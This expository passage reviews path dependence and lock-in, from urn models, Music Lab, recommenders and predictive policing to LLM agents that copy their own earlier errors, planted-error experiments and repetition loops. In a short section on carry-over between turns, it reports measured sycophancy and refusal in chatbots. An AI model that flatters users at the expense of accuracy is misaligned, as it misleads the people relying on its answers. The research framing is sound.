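Scott Page (2006) objected in *Path Dependence* that the term had become little more than a fashionable way to say that history matters. He distinguished effects on the next outcome from effects on the long run. In one of his urn models, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so early draws affect later ones but every run still approaches an even split. A note could likewise influence an agent for ten steps without changing its final diagnosis.

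Page reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order of events matters. He calls a process "phat" dependent, using an anagram of "path", if only the totals matter, as in the Pólya urn. Under a broader definition, which requires only that events along the way affect the long-run outcome, the Pólya urn is path-dependent too. In Arthur's model, each adopter looks only at the current totals, but the order in which R-types and S-types arrive determines what those totals become.

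The best way to clean up an agent's memory depends on whether the order of its notes matters. If only the number of notes of each kind matters, a wrong note does equal harm wherever it sits in the file. If the agent interprets later notes in light of earlier ones, removing the first wrong note may help more than removing the latest. Shuffling the notes without changing their wording would show whether order has an effect.

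Page also argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to affect the long run. An urn example shows why they aren't necessary. The urn starts with ten red balls and ten of another colour. Each ball drawn is discarded until only one is left, which is then drawn and put back repeatedly. While balls are being discarded, each red draw makes red less likely next time, but the colour of the last ball still fixes every later draw. An agent that rules out each suspect after one careless test could similarly be left with a final suspect that none of its earlier notes supported.

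In Page's account, history matters in the QWERTY case because one choice shuts out another. Most people want only one typewriter, so each sale of one design takes a customer from the other. If people were happy to own two, QWERTY's popularity wouldn't stop them from buying a rival as well. An agent's limited number of steps has a similar effect. Running twenty cache tests leaves fewer steps for investigating the nightly job, even if the tests don't make the agent any surer that the cache is at fault.

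Increasing returns aren't sufficient for path dependence either, because one option may have much stronger returns than the rest. Petrol, steam and electric cars all benefited from wider use a century ago, but Page thinks petrol would probably win almost every time if history could be rerun. In a 1983 paper, Arthur treats petrol's win as a likely accident. Petrol gained a small lead over steam in the late 1890s, and Arthur suggests that steam might well have been better if engineers had developed it properly. Researchers can test whether a software agent's outcome was an accident by rerunning the agent.

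### Testing an agent for lock-in

A fork test begins like the test that separates an urn from a biased coin. The researcher copies the run just after the cache note, changes the note in some copies to blame the nightly job, and lets them all continue. Each copy has to include any files and databases the agent has changed, since these also carry the effects of its earlier actions. A third set of copies has a neutral note for comparison, which reads "the cause is still unknown". Each set needs perhaps a hundred copies, because even identical copies may end differently. If 80 runs with the original note end by blaming the cache, but only 30 with the neutral note do, the early note changed the outcome. If the figures are 80 and 78, it made little difference.

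The effect of an edit depends on when it is made. In the adoption example, switching the first adopter from A to B before anyone else arrives cuts A's chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3. When A is ahead by ten, switching one adopter only reduces the lead to eight, and every later adopter still chooses A. Similarly, changing the first of forty notes may have no effect if the other thirty-nine repeat it. A researcher who finds no effect late in a run should repeat the edit at an earlier point.

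The researcher then tests whether contrary evidence changes the diagnosis in the runs that settled on the cache. In some of these runs, the researcher leaves the nightly job's log in a folder the agent can open and does not intervene. In others, the researcher puts the log directly into the agent's context. An agent that never opens the log but changes its diagnosis when given it is locked in only until someone intervenes. An agent that still blames the cache with the log in its context is more seriously locked in.

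The log also has to be convincing enough. To check this, the researcher gives it to copies of the same model whose contexts hold a neutral record of the same length. If 90 out of 100 of these copies find the fault but only 20 out of 100 runs with the cache notes do, the notes are probably preventing correction. If neither group finds it, the log may be too obscure or the model not capable enough. Increasing the evidence gradually, from one line of the log to the whole log and then to a failing test, is also useful. Like the subsidy in Arthur's model, it measures how much it takes to move the system.

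An agent can be locked in even if it could eventually escape. Page cites a theorem showing that if a system has a finite number of states, fixed rules and some route from every state to every other, its long-run pattern of behaviour doesn't depend on its history. A language model with fixed weights and a limited context could meet these conditions if its random choices leave every word possible and nothing outside it changes. But as Page notes, the long run may be too far away to matter. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping the cache theory at each step, it will drop it within a hundred steps in only about 1% of runs. A claim of lock-in should therefore specify a number of steps.

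### Problems that resemble lock-in

An agent can keep making mistakes or never change its answer for several reasons other than lock-in. The fork test gives a different pattern of results for most of these reasons.

| Explanation | Effect of changing the early note | Effect of supplying the nightly job's log |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Changes the final diagnosis | Little effect, or a correction the agent wouldn't have found alone |
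| Independent errors | Leaves the rate of new mistakes unchanged | Corrects one mistake but doesn't prevent others |
| Decline in long contexts | Little effect | Often fails, even when the rest of the context is neutral |
| Fixed preference of the model | Little effect | Depends on how strong the preference is |
| Justified convergence | Little effect | Little effect, because the log contains no good evidence against the answer |

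Independent errors can add up quickly. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, whatever it wrote before. After fifty steps, 64% of runs will contain at least one mistake, and that share rises in longer runs. Correcting the cache note removes one error, but the edited copies go on making new ones at the same rate. These mistakes will also tend to be unrelated, such as a misread price or a mistyped command, whereas many of the mistakes in a locked-in run will concern the cache.

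A model may also perform worse as its context grows, regardless of what the text contains. Replacing "cache" with "nightly job" barely changes the length, so any large effect must come from the content. To test the effect of length, the researcher can replace the whole record with irrelevant text of the same length. If the agent does just as badly, length is the more likely cause.

An agent with a fixed preference attributes the stale data to the cache because its model tends to make that diagnosis whenever data is stale. Copies of the agent reach the same diagnosis whatever the first note was. This agent may be as hard to correct as one in lock-in, but deleting its notes won't help, because it will probably write the same ones again.

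Justified convergence can look the same as a fixed preference. If the cache is broken, a good agent should blame it whatever its first note said. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the fault instead of the note. If the nightly job is broken instead, a good agent will blame the job, while an agent with a fixed preference will still blame the cache. A good agent should also resist weak evidence. If the cache is at fault and an engineer supplies an old, harmless error message from the nightly job, the agent is right to keep its diagnosis.

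These alternatives weaken some of the evidence that agents get stuck. In the debugging runs that Jiang and colleagues traced, agents seldom ended with a diagnosis outside the first files they opened. Lock-in could produce that pattern, but so could good searching or a fixed preference for certain kinds of file. Forking the runs and starting the copies in a different file would help separate these explanations.

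## Evidence from recommender systems and predictive policing

A music service learns whether people like a song only if they play it, and they mostly play what the service shows them. A police force that sends officers to the districts with the most recorded crime will record most of its new crime there too. In both cases the evidence is selective. The system's earlier choices determine what evidence it collects next, so the record reflects where the system looked as well as what was there to find.

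Visible popularity counts can also change what people choose. A listener who sees that 500 people have downloaded a song may be more willing to try it, even if the service shows every song equally often. This effect is separate from the way selective evidence distorts what the system learns, but either can turn a small early lead into a larger one.

### The Music Lab experiment

A fork test needs many copies of the same process, which real markets don't provide. So for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built their own market, a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers and young adults, could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

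The site randomly assigned participants to nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with zero downloads, so the eight worlds initially differed only by chance. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no counts.

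They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. The first version listed the songs in random order, and the second put the most downloaded songs at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that people in the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song when the order was random, and almost 50% when the list was sorted. For a song of middling popularity, the chance fell from about 7% to 5%.

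Success was more unequal in every world than in the group without counts. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality and is 0 if all songs get equal downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the worlds with random order and from 0.45 to 0.56 in those with sorted lists. In the second version, it was about 0.19 for the group without counts.

Visible download counts also made success harder to predict. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in its download share between pairs of worlds, then did the same for random halves of the group without counts. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did. Because the site had assigned people at random, the visible counts must have caused the extra difference. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never became big hits, but songs in between could end up almost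 anywhere. Sorting the list increased unpredictability by about 50%, although the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Salganik and Watts later repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were mostly older. Inequality was similar, but the outcomes were more predictable. Participants in the worlds listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the earlier experiment, and Salganik and Watts suspect that this kept good songs from being overlooked.

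### How long an early lead lasts

Music Lab is the clearest randomised test of path dependence in this field, but it is much weaker evidence of lock-in. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking by quality. When songs were listed in random order, the average correlation across the eight worlds rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half. Samples of the same size from the group that saw no download counts reached only 0.79, so the effect of early accidents had almost gone. With sorted lists, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against 0.75 without counts, and one world's ranking moved slightly further from the quality ranking.

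Salganik and Watts reported that inequality and unpredictability levelled off during the experiments, and they expected little change with more participants. But they measured total downloads, which include all the early ones, so the totals can look stable even when new listeners are choosing differently.

In a later Music Lab experiment, Salganik and Watts did something close to editing an agent's notes. In two worlds, they let a ranking form and then reversed it, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the download count of the least popular. The false counts drew downloads to the worse songs, but in all 20 pairs where the reversal favoured the worse song, that song's advantage then shrank. The later participants again downloaded the original top song more than the original bottom song, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended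 before the recovery was complete.

Van de Rijt's explanation for the recovery is that a worse option can keep its lead only if the chance that the next person chooses it is at least as large as its share of past choices. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When everyone before them agreed on the wrong answer, 37% followed, but only 9% did when one person had given the right answer. If only 37% of newcomers follow a wrong majority, it will soon stop being a majority. In van de Rijt's own experiment, much longer sequences of people made seven choices between two options, and the better option ended up ahead in every trial.

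That isn't always true, however. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) found that lock-in depends heavily on how people respond to a very small majority. Suppose that 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B when the two are equally popular. If people care mainly about which option is ahead, the chance that the next person chooses A might jump from 35% when A is just behind to 55% when it is just ahead. A's narrow lead then tends to grow, and it can last indefinitely. If the chance rises only from 42% to 48%, a narrow lead for A tends to disappear, because people are still more likely to choose B.

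Lock-in on the worse option is possible whenever the jump is larger than the gap in quality, which is 10 percentage points in this example. It is also possible with a smaller jump if people respond very strongly to large majorities. But when Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three sets of experiments, comparing the jump with the quality gap correctly predicted most cases of lock-in. This helps to explain why groups often settled on the wrong answer to some factual questions but never to others.

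### Recommenders and concentrated sales

A recommender system, a program that suggests products or songs to users, can create such a jump by always suggesting the current leader. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) analysed a market with two products, white and black. Without recommendations, each customer buys white with probability p. The system recommends whichever product has sold more, and the customer accepts with probability r. White's chance of the next sale is therefore p(1 − r) + r when it leads and p(1 − r) when it trails.

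With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, those chances are 85% and 35%. White's share of sales settles at 85% in 73% of runs. In the other 27%, it settles at 35%, even though 70% of customers would have chosen white without the recommender. With a stronger preference and a weaker recommender (p = 0.9 and r = 0.25), white always ends up ahead, with about 93% of sales.

Recommendations can also make sales more equal by accident. With p = 0.6 and r = 0.25, white ends up with either 70% or 45% of sales. A 45 to 55 split is more even than the original 60 to 40, but it favours the product that fewer people wanted.

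Real recommenders usually compare customers with one another, so Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 customers choosing among 50 products. Each customer preferred certain kinds of product but knew of only a few of the 50. A recommendation made the customer aware of a product and temporarily made it more attractive. In the main comparison, they averaged the results of 1,000 simulated markets for each recommender.

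| What the system recommends | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 |
| The product with the lowest sales | 0.45 |
| The product with median sales | 0.61 |
| The favourite of similar customers, with a penalty for overall popularity | 0.74 |
| The favourite of similar customers | 0.81 |
| The five best sellers | 0.85 |

Even the system that penalised popular products made sales slightly more concentrated, because it still relied on past sales and rarely recommended products that had hardly sold. But its customers each knew of more products (6.8, up from 6.0) and bought a slightly wider range. A recommender can therefore increase variety for each customer while reducing it across the market, because it recommends products that are new to the customer but already popular with others.

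Whether this counts as harm depends partly on what customers used before. Concentration rises if they had no recommendations and falls if they relied on best-seller lists. It also matters how strong the recommendations are. Fleder and Hosanagar found that customers bought products closer to their tastes when recommendations only told them about products, but further from their tastes when recommendations also pushed the products strongly, though choosing quickly may have some value.

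These results come from simulations, and the field evidence that Fleder and Hosanagar review is inconclusive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2007 that one company's online sales were slightly more varied than its offline sales. Online shops have search engines as well as recommenders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recommendations. It suggests that any concentrating effect of recommendations was too weak to cancel the extra variety of shopping online.

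In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney and colleagues (2017) used another simulation to test whether customers buy the same things because those things suit them best, in which case there would be little to worry about. "Algorithmic confounding" is their term for training a recommender on choices that its own earlier recommendations influenced. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a tool for such simulations, describes the set-up. Each user sees a list of items that the system predicts they will value and picks one with imperfect knowledge of how much they will like it. An item's position on the list also affects the choice. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers compare a system that trains only once with one that keeps retraining on users' choices.

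The feedback made users' behaviour more alike than recommendations that perfectly matched their preferences would have. Chaney and colleagues found no corresponding gain in utility, the value users got from the items. A company that looked only at clicks could easily miss this, because users click on what it shows them.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies selective evidence without any popularity effect. In its model, one officer patrols one of two districts each day. A program picks the district at random, with probability proportional to the incidents already on record there. If the officer sees a crime, it is added to the record and makes a return visit more likely. The researchers generously assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. The aim is for each district's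 share of patrols to match its share of crime.

If crime is equally common in both districts, the record behaves like a Pólya urn in which some draws add no ball, so the program may send 80% of patrols to one district indefinitely. More data won't correct the split, because 80% of the newly recorded incidents will come from that district too.

Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. B should get about 52% of patrols. If B's share of the record is x, however, the chance that the next recorded incident comes from B is

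0.11x / (0.10(1 − x) + 0.11x),

which is larger than x for every share between 0 and 1. B's share therefore tends to rise wherever it starts, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches 100%. The program correctly identifies the district with more crime but gets the size of the difference completely wrong.

With rates this close, the runaway would be far too slow to matter. If B's share followed its average drift, the record would have to grow more than ten-billion-fold for the share to rise from 50% to 90%. Over any realistic period, random early draws, as in a Pólya urn, would affect the share much more.

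Larger differences between districts and a limited memory speed up lock-in. Ensign and colleagues ran their model with data from Oakland, California, where one district had 609 recorded incidents and another, chosen at random, had 7. Estimates of drug use from health surveys suggested a much smaller difference, 3.69 incidents a day against 2.36, so the first district should have received 61% of patrols. In the simulation, each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 days, the program was sending the officer only to the first district. The same happened when they compared the first district with Oakland's second-highest district, although the first district's correct share was then 57%.

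Crimes that residents report can reach the record wherever the officer is. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if reports and discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' equations give B a long-run share of about 54% instead of 100%. Even if reports have only a tenth of the weight, the share is about 62%. A small amount of evidence that doesn't depend on the patrols prevents most of the distortion, but not all. These figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

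### Discounting what the patrols were likely to find

The researchers' correction discards more of the incidents from districts that the officer was already likely to visit. After the officer finds a crime, the program draws a district again by the same method and records the incident only if this second draw gives the other district.

Suppose that 90% of patrols go to A, 10% go to B, and a patrol in either district finds a crime 10% of the time. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The program keeps 10% of the incidents from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each. The new data correctly show equal crime rates, even though patrols were unequal.

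Suppose district A's share of the record is x, and the chances of finding a crime are a in district A and b in district B. The probability of a new record is then x · a · (1 − x) for A and (1 − x) · b · x for B. Both include the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio a to b whatever the current share. In simulations, the corrected urn moved towards the true crime rates both with and without residents' reports. When reports are included, the program applies the discount only to the officer's discoveries and gives extra weight to reports from the unvisited district.

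Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. The filter changes only PredPol's input data, so it can be used without altering the program. In one-year simulations, PredPol's unfiltered predictions varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct rates. With the filter, they fluctuated around the correct rates but remained noisy.

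The method wastes data by discarding 82 of the 100 incidents in the example. Weighting each incident by the inverse of the chance that officers visit its district would keep them all, and survey statisticians have long used such weights. But no weighting can recover information about a district that nobody visits. The correction also works only if officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. If they overlook half the crime in B alone, the corrected record will still show too little crime there.

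### What carries over to AI systems

Selective evidence carries over most directly to AI agents. Suppose the online shop's agent searches the cache's logs 90 times and the nightly job's logs 10 times, and half the searches in each place turn up something odd. Its notes will contain 45 oddities about the cache and five about the job. Although the rate is the same in both places, the notes will look like strong evidence against the cache. An agent that saves its findings could avoid this mistake only if it also recorded where it searched, including searches that found nothing.

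Popularity effects can occur without users. If a search step favours notes that the agent has used often, a note can stay near the top of the results because it was there before.

The models fit less well where the content of a record matters. In the policing urn, all incidents from a district are interchangeable, but a language model can read a note and reject it for citing no evidence. A filter that discarded notes at random might also throw away the one log line that proves the nightly job is at fault. The discount therefore works better with many weak clues than with a few decisive ones.

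Music Lab's results are less reassuring for a single agent, because no newcomer brings a separate opinion to the agent's notes. In Music Lab, each new participant could listen to a song and judge it by their own taste, and worlds moved back towards quality because enough people ignored the counts. When an agent rereads its notes, the same model that wrote the cache note decides whether to rely on it, though the model may reason well enough to reject the note.

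## How errors in a transcript lead to more errors

A long run can fail without any feedback from its transcript. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ. Setting this equal to a target probability s and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes with that probability:

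n = ln s / ln p.

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the formula gives about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it gives about 693, so a tenfold cut in the error rate makes the run about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can finish.

Real runs can do better or worse than this baseline. An agent may notice a mistake and fix it, so one error doesn't end the run. Or its accuracy may fall as mistakes pile up in the transcript, so the run fails sooner than the formula predicts.

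### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls in a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. In the first experiments, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

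All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. This drop reflects new mistakes, not just old ones carried forward, because the researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

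The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting level, so length causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and this further fall is self-conditioning.

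The researchers set the error rate themselves and kept the task and length the same, so the difference at turn 100 must come from the errors they inserted. Ordinary transcripts couldn't have shown this, for the same reason that draws alone can't distinguish an urn from a biased coin.

The experiment comes close to measuring an urn function for mistakes. As with the memory of wrong notes, the error rate can rise with the share of past errors without causing lock-in. If a model errs 2% of the time after a history with no errors and 20% of the time after a history of only errors, and the rate rises linearly in between, its share of errors settles at only about 2.4%.

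Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Larger models are better at producing such continuations, so size alone may not help.

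### Inheriting a wrong value

Suppose the shop's agent counts 14 skipped products but writes down 41. Every later figure that uses the 41 will be wrong, even if the agent makes no further mistakes. Correcting the 41 solves this problem completely. An agent that has become more error-prone needs a different repair, but counting wrong answers alone doesn't show which problem the agent has.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning, on a 400-step bookkeeping task. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, flag duplicates and keep a count of the records so far. With an unedited transcript, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited the model's own transcript once, at about step 100, to make the count ten too high.

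In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and had not returned to the true count 16 to 20 steps later. It still added one correctly each time, so by the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used, it had made no new mistakes. When Serval put the true count in front of every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

In another test, a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run. On one machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count, but the error rate on the additions was only 0.6%, compared with 0.8% without the block. The count rarely recovered after an error, so most of the wrong lines probably carried an earlier error forward.

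### Why models copy their mistakes

When an agent calls a tool and the call fails, the software normally adds both the call and the error message to the transcript. The message should make the agent less likely to try the same call again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, checked whether it does, using a quantity called corrective gain:

G = ln P(call, before the attempt) − ln P(call, after the failure is on record).

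P is the probability that the model writes that exact call. A positive G means that the record makes a repeat less likely. G was negative in all six models that Gumaan tested. It averaged −17.4 for a whole call, or about −1.03 per token, so the record multiplied the odds of each token by 2.8.

The record does two things at once: it puts the wording of the call in front of the model, and it reports that the call failed. Gumaan separated them by adding a version in which the software acknowledges the call without reporting success or failure:

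−G = [ln P(neutral record) − ln P(before)] + [ln P(failure record) − ln P(neutral record)].

The first bracket is the effect of the wording and the second is the effect of the meaning. In simulated office tasks, the wording accounted for 83% of the total. The error message itself made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second test, with real error messages from broken Python programs, the meaning made a repeat slightly less likely. So the models did respond somewhat to the message, but the wording had a far stronger effect.

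Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the model always picked the most likely token, it reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the attempt. If the wording of the recorded call causes most of this repetition, a clearer error message won't help much, but rewording the record might.

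All six models were small, however, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. After a call failed, the smallest model gave that same call a probability of 0.88, while a model with 1.2 billion parameters gave it 0.25. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan gives the 38 billion estimate mainly to warn against using it.

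Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Pigeonholing*, named for what happens when a bad context confines a model to a narrow set of answers. They planted a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply and asked the same question again, without hinting that the answer was wrong. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37%. On programming problems, five earlier turns of wrong code lowered accuracy by 36%, though the researchers had picked problems that each model had already failed once.

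In three small open-weight models, one planted mistake reduced accuracy by 10–42%, and five reduced it by 24–62%. The models were mostly copying the planted answer. When seven small models answered a hard four-option science question wrongly after five planted errors, they chose the planted option in 65–94% of cases, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. The researchers picked the planted option at random, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake the model was inclined to make.

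Models can also copy text that contains no errors. Asked the same open-ended question 50 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies on average. When its context included one of its own replies five times, it gave about eight. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, going from 48 to 46. The Gemini result looks like the opposite of Vo and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's answers became more varied when its context included its earlier ones. But GPT-4o was given a list of its successive answers, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 were given one answer repeated, which they may be more likely to continue as a pattern.

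Planted mistakes differ somewhat from a model's own. Nam and colleagues trained small models to ignore planted errors, which substantially raised their accuracy after such errors. The training did not reliably help the models correct their own failed attempts, perhaps because they couldn't solve those problems in the first place.

### When repetition loops lock

At the extreme, a model repeats the same line until it reaches its token limit. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when the model can still escape this loop. The probability of one more copy of the line is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of m more copies is the product of m such numbers. A loop locks if all these probabilities are exactly 1.

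Whether the model can escape a loop depends on how the software picks tokens. If the software draws from all possible tokens according to their probabilities, there is always some chance of escape. Many systems instead use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90%. If the next token of the loop already has a probability of 90%, the software discards every alternative, even though the model gives them a combined probability of 10%.

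Chen and Wang repeated passages up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of continuing rose steeply over the first few repetitions. No test sentences locked without a threshold, but with a 90% threshold, half had locked at every token after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

An unlocked loop can still last too long. Under the default settings, Qwen3-4B looped until it hit the length limit in 59 of 360 outputs of structured text, such as tables and data files. With the threshold removed and the temperature (the setting for randomness) at 0.6, it still did so in 53. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number to 24.

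Software can also penalise tokens that would extend a repetition. A penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the threshold probability at which the loop locks. A penalty that grows with every copy eventually forces the model out of the loop, if it counts copies far enough back. Chen and Wang added a growing penalty to DRY, a widely used method, and the number of outputs that looped to the limit fell from 150 to 0 out of 1,800. Neither version can recognise repetition that the user wants, so success on requests to repeat a text word for word fell from over 90% to about 10%.

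These results apply to identical text, but the shop's agent can blame the cache in different words each time, which a penalty on repeated tokens wouldn't prevent. An agent also receives new tool results between its actions, which change the context and may help it stop repeating itself.

### Carry-over between turns

A type of behaviour can also persist without any repeated text. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tracked three types across conversations: hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). They treated each conversation as a chain with two states, in which a turn either shows the behaviour or doesn't.

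Let a be the probability that the behaviour continues after a turn that shows it, and b the probability that it stays absent after a turn that doesn't. If the previous turn makes no difference, a + b = 1. Any excess over 1 is the gap between the two chances of seeing the behaviour next. In such a chain, the gap after k turns is (a + b − 1)ᵏ. The averages for three open models, with one dataset for each behaviour, give:

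| Behaviour | Chance after a turn that shows it | Chance after a turn that doesn't | Gap after one turn | Gap after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 33% | 57 points | 19 points |
| Sycophancy, when the user suggests a wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 14 points | 0.3 points |
| Hallucination | 74% | 62% | 12 points | 0.2 points |

By this measure, a single wrong answer has almost no influence three questions later. The measure slightly understates the effect, because Simhi and colleagues found that turns two and three steps back also had a small direct influence.

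A bigger problem is that each question resembled the one before it. A model that knows little about a subject will get several related questions wrong even if no answer affects the next. When the researchers shuffled the questions, most of the carry-over disappeared. They conclude that carry-over needs a coherent conversation, but shuffling would have the same effect if related questions were similar in difficulty.

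A further test with Llama 3.1 8B compared answers to the same question after different previous turns. The value of a + b was only 1.03 for the two sets of factual questions, and 1.05 and 1.17 for the two sets of requests that a model might refuse. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested only on related questions, scored between 1.02 and 1.14 on factual ones. These results are weak evidence that one factual error causes the next when the questions are separate. The running sum favours self-conditioning much more, because every turn has the same form and builds on the last answer.

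### Models that reason before answering

Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which makes a model write out its reasoning before each answer. In this mode, self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to show their steps did not have this effect, so Qwen3's training for thinking mode, which rewards right answers rather than likely continuations, probably matters.

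The researchers also noticed that the Qwen3 models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. The models can ignore those answers in the running sum task because the dictionary and all the words they need are still in the context. An agent in the middle of a repair can't ignore what it wrote as easily, since it needs to know which files it changed and the results of its tests.

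Reasoning helps less when the task directs the model to its earlier work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models hard problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of the puzzles when it saw no earlier solutions, 43% with one wrong solution and 25% with two. Models from the same family ignored their errors in the running sum, but here the model had to read the errors and did much worse.

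The strongest models lost far less accuracy. On four sets of competition math problems, one wrong draft changed GPT-5's accuracy by +1 to −6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0 to −4. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so changes of this size are hard to tell from noise. The drafts also came from other models, which may make them easier to reject than a model's own work.

Telling the models that a draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. In the Game of 24, where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of two calculations exactly, new attempts still resembled the wrong draft more than attempts made without a draft did. This fits Gumaan's result that the label "failed" has less influence than the text it labels. Cheng and colleagues also let GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, revise its own answers over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell, while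 the accuracy of a majority vote over separate attempts rose.

Written reasoning is itself a transcript, and errors can spread inside it. *FoE* (2026) describes how a model reuses a wrong value or assumption later in the same chain of reasoning and derives further errors from it. Correcting one of the later errors usually doesn't help for long, because the model can still derive more from the original. A long context can also weaken a model's checking of its own work. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), extra context led models to start fewer checks. The researchers then added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" to the same reasoning, with and without the long input. Accuracy improved in both cases, but it improved more without the long input.

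### Long agent tasks

Inherited errors remain common in agents built on 2026 models. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 data-analysis tasks with an average of 33 requests each. Later requests build on earlier results, change a definition for one question only, or return to an older version of the analysis. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of requests correctly. Across the models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last.

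The researchers used an AI agent to classify the wrong answers and had people check a sample. Errors specific to long tasks ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi K2.6. The most common of these were cascade errors, in which the tested agent handles the current request correctly but starts from a wrong result it produced earlier.

These cascades consist of inherited values, so they don't contradict the Qwen3 result. Suppose each request depends on the one before it and the agent makes a new mistake on 2% of requests throughout. Accuracy would fall 47 points, from 98% on the first request to 51% on the 33rd, without any self-conditioning. A steep decline therefore doesn't prove that the model is getting worse at individual steps. This example doesn't explain the measured decline, though, because the real tasks are not single chains and their later requests are often harder.

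Some of the decline may come from less checking. The agents took about four fewer steps per request late in a task than at the start, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents relied more on results they already had. The five models are no longer the newest, and a model that makes new mistakes less often would start fewer cascades. But one uncorrected mistake is enough to start a cascade, so better accuracy on single steps delays the problem without removing it.

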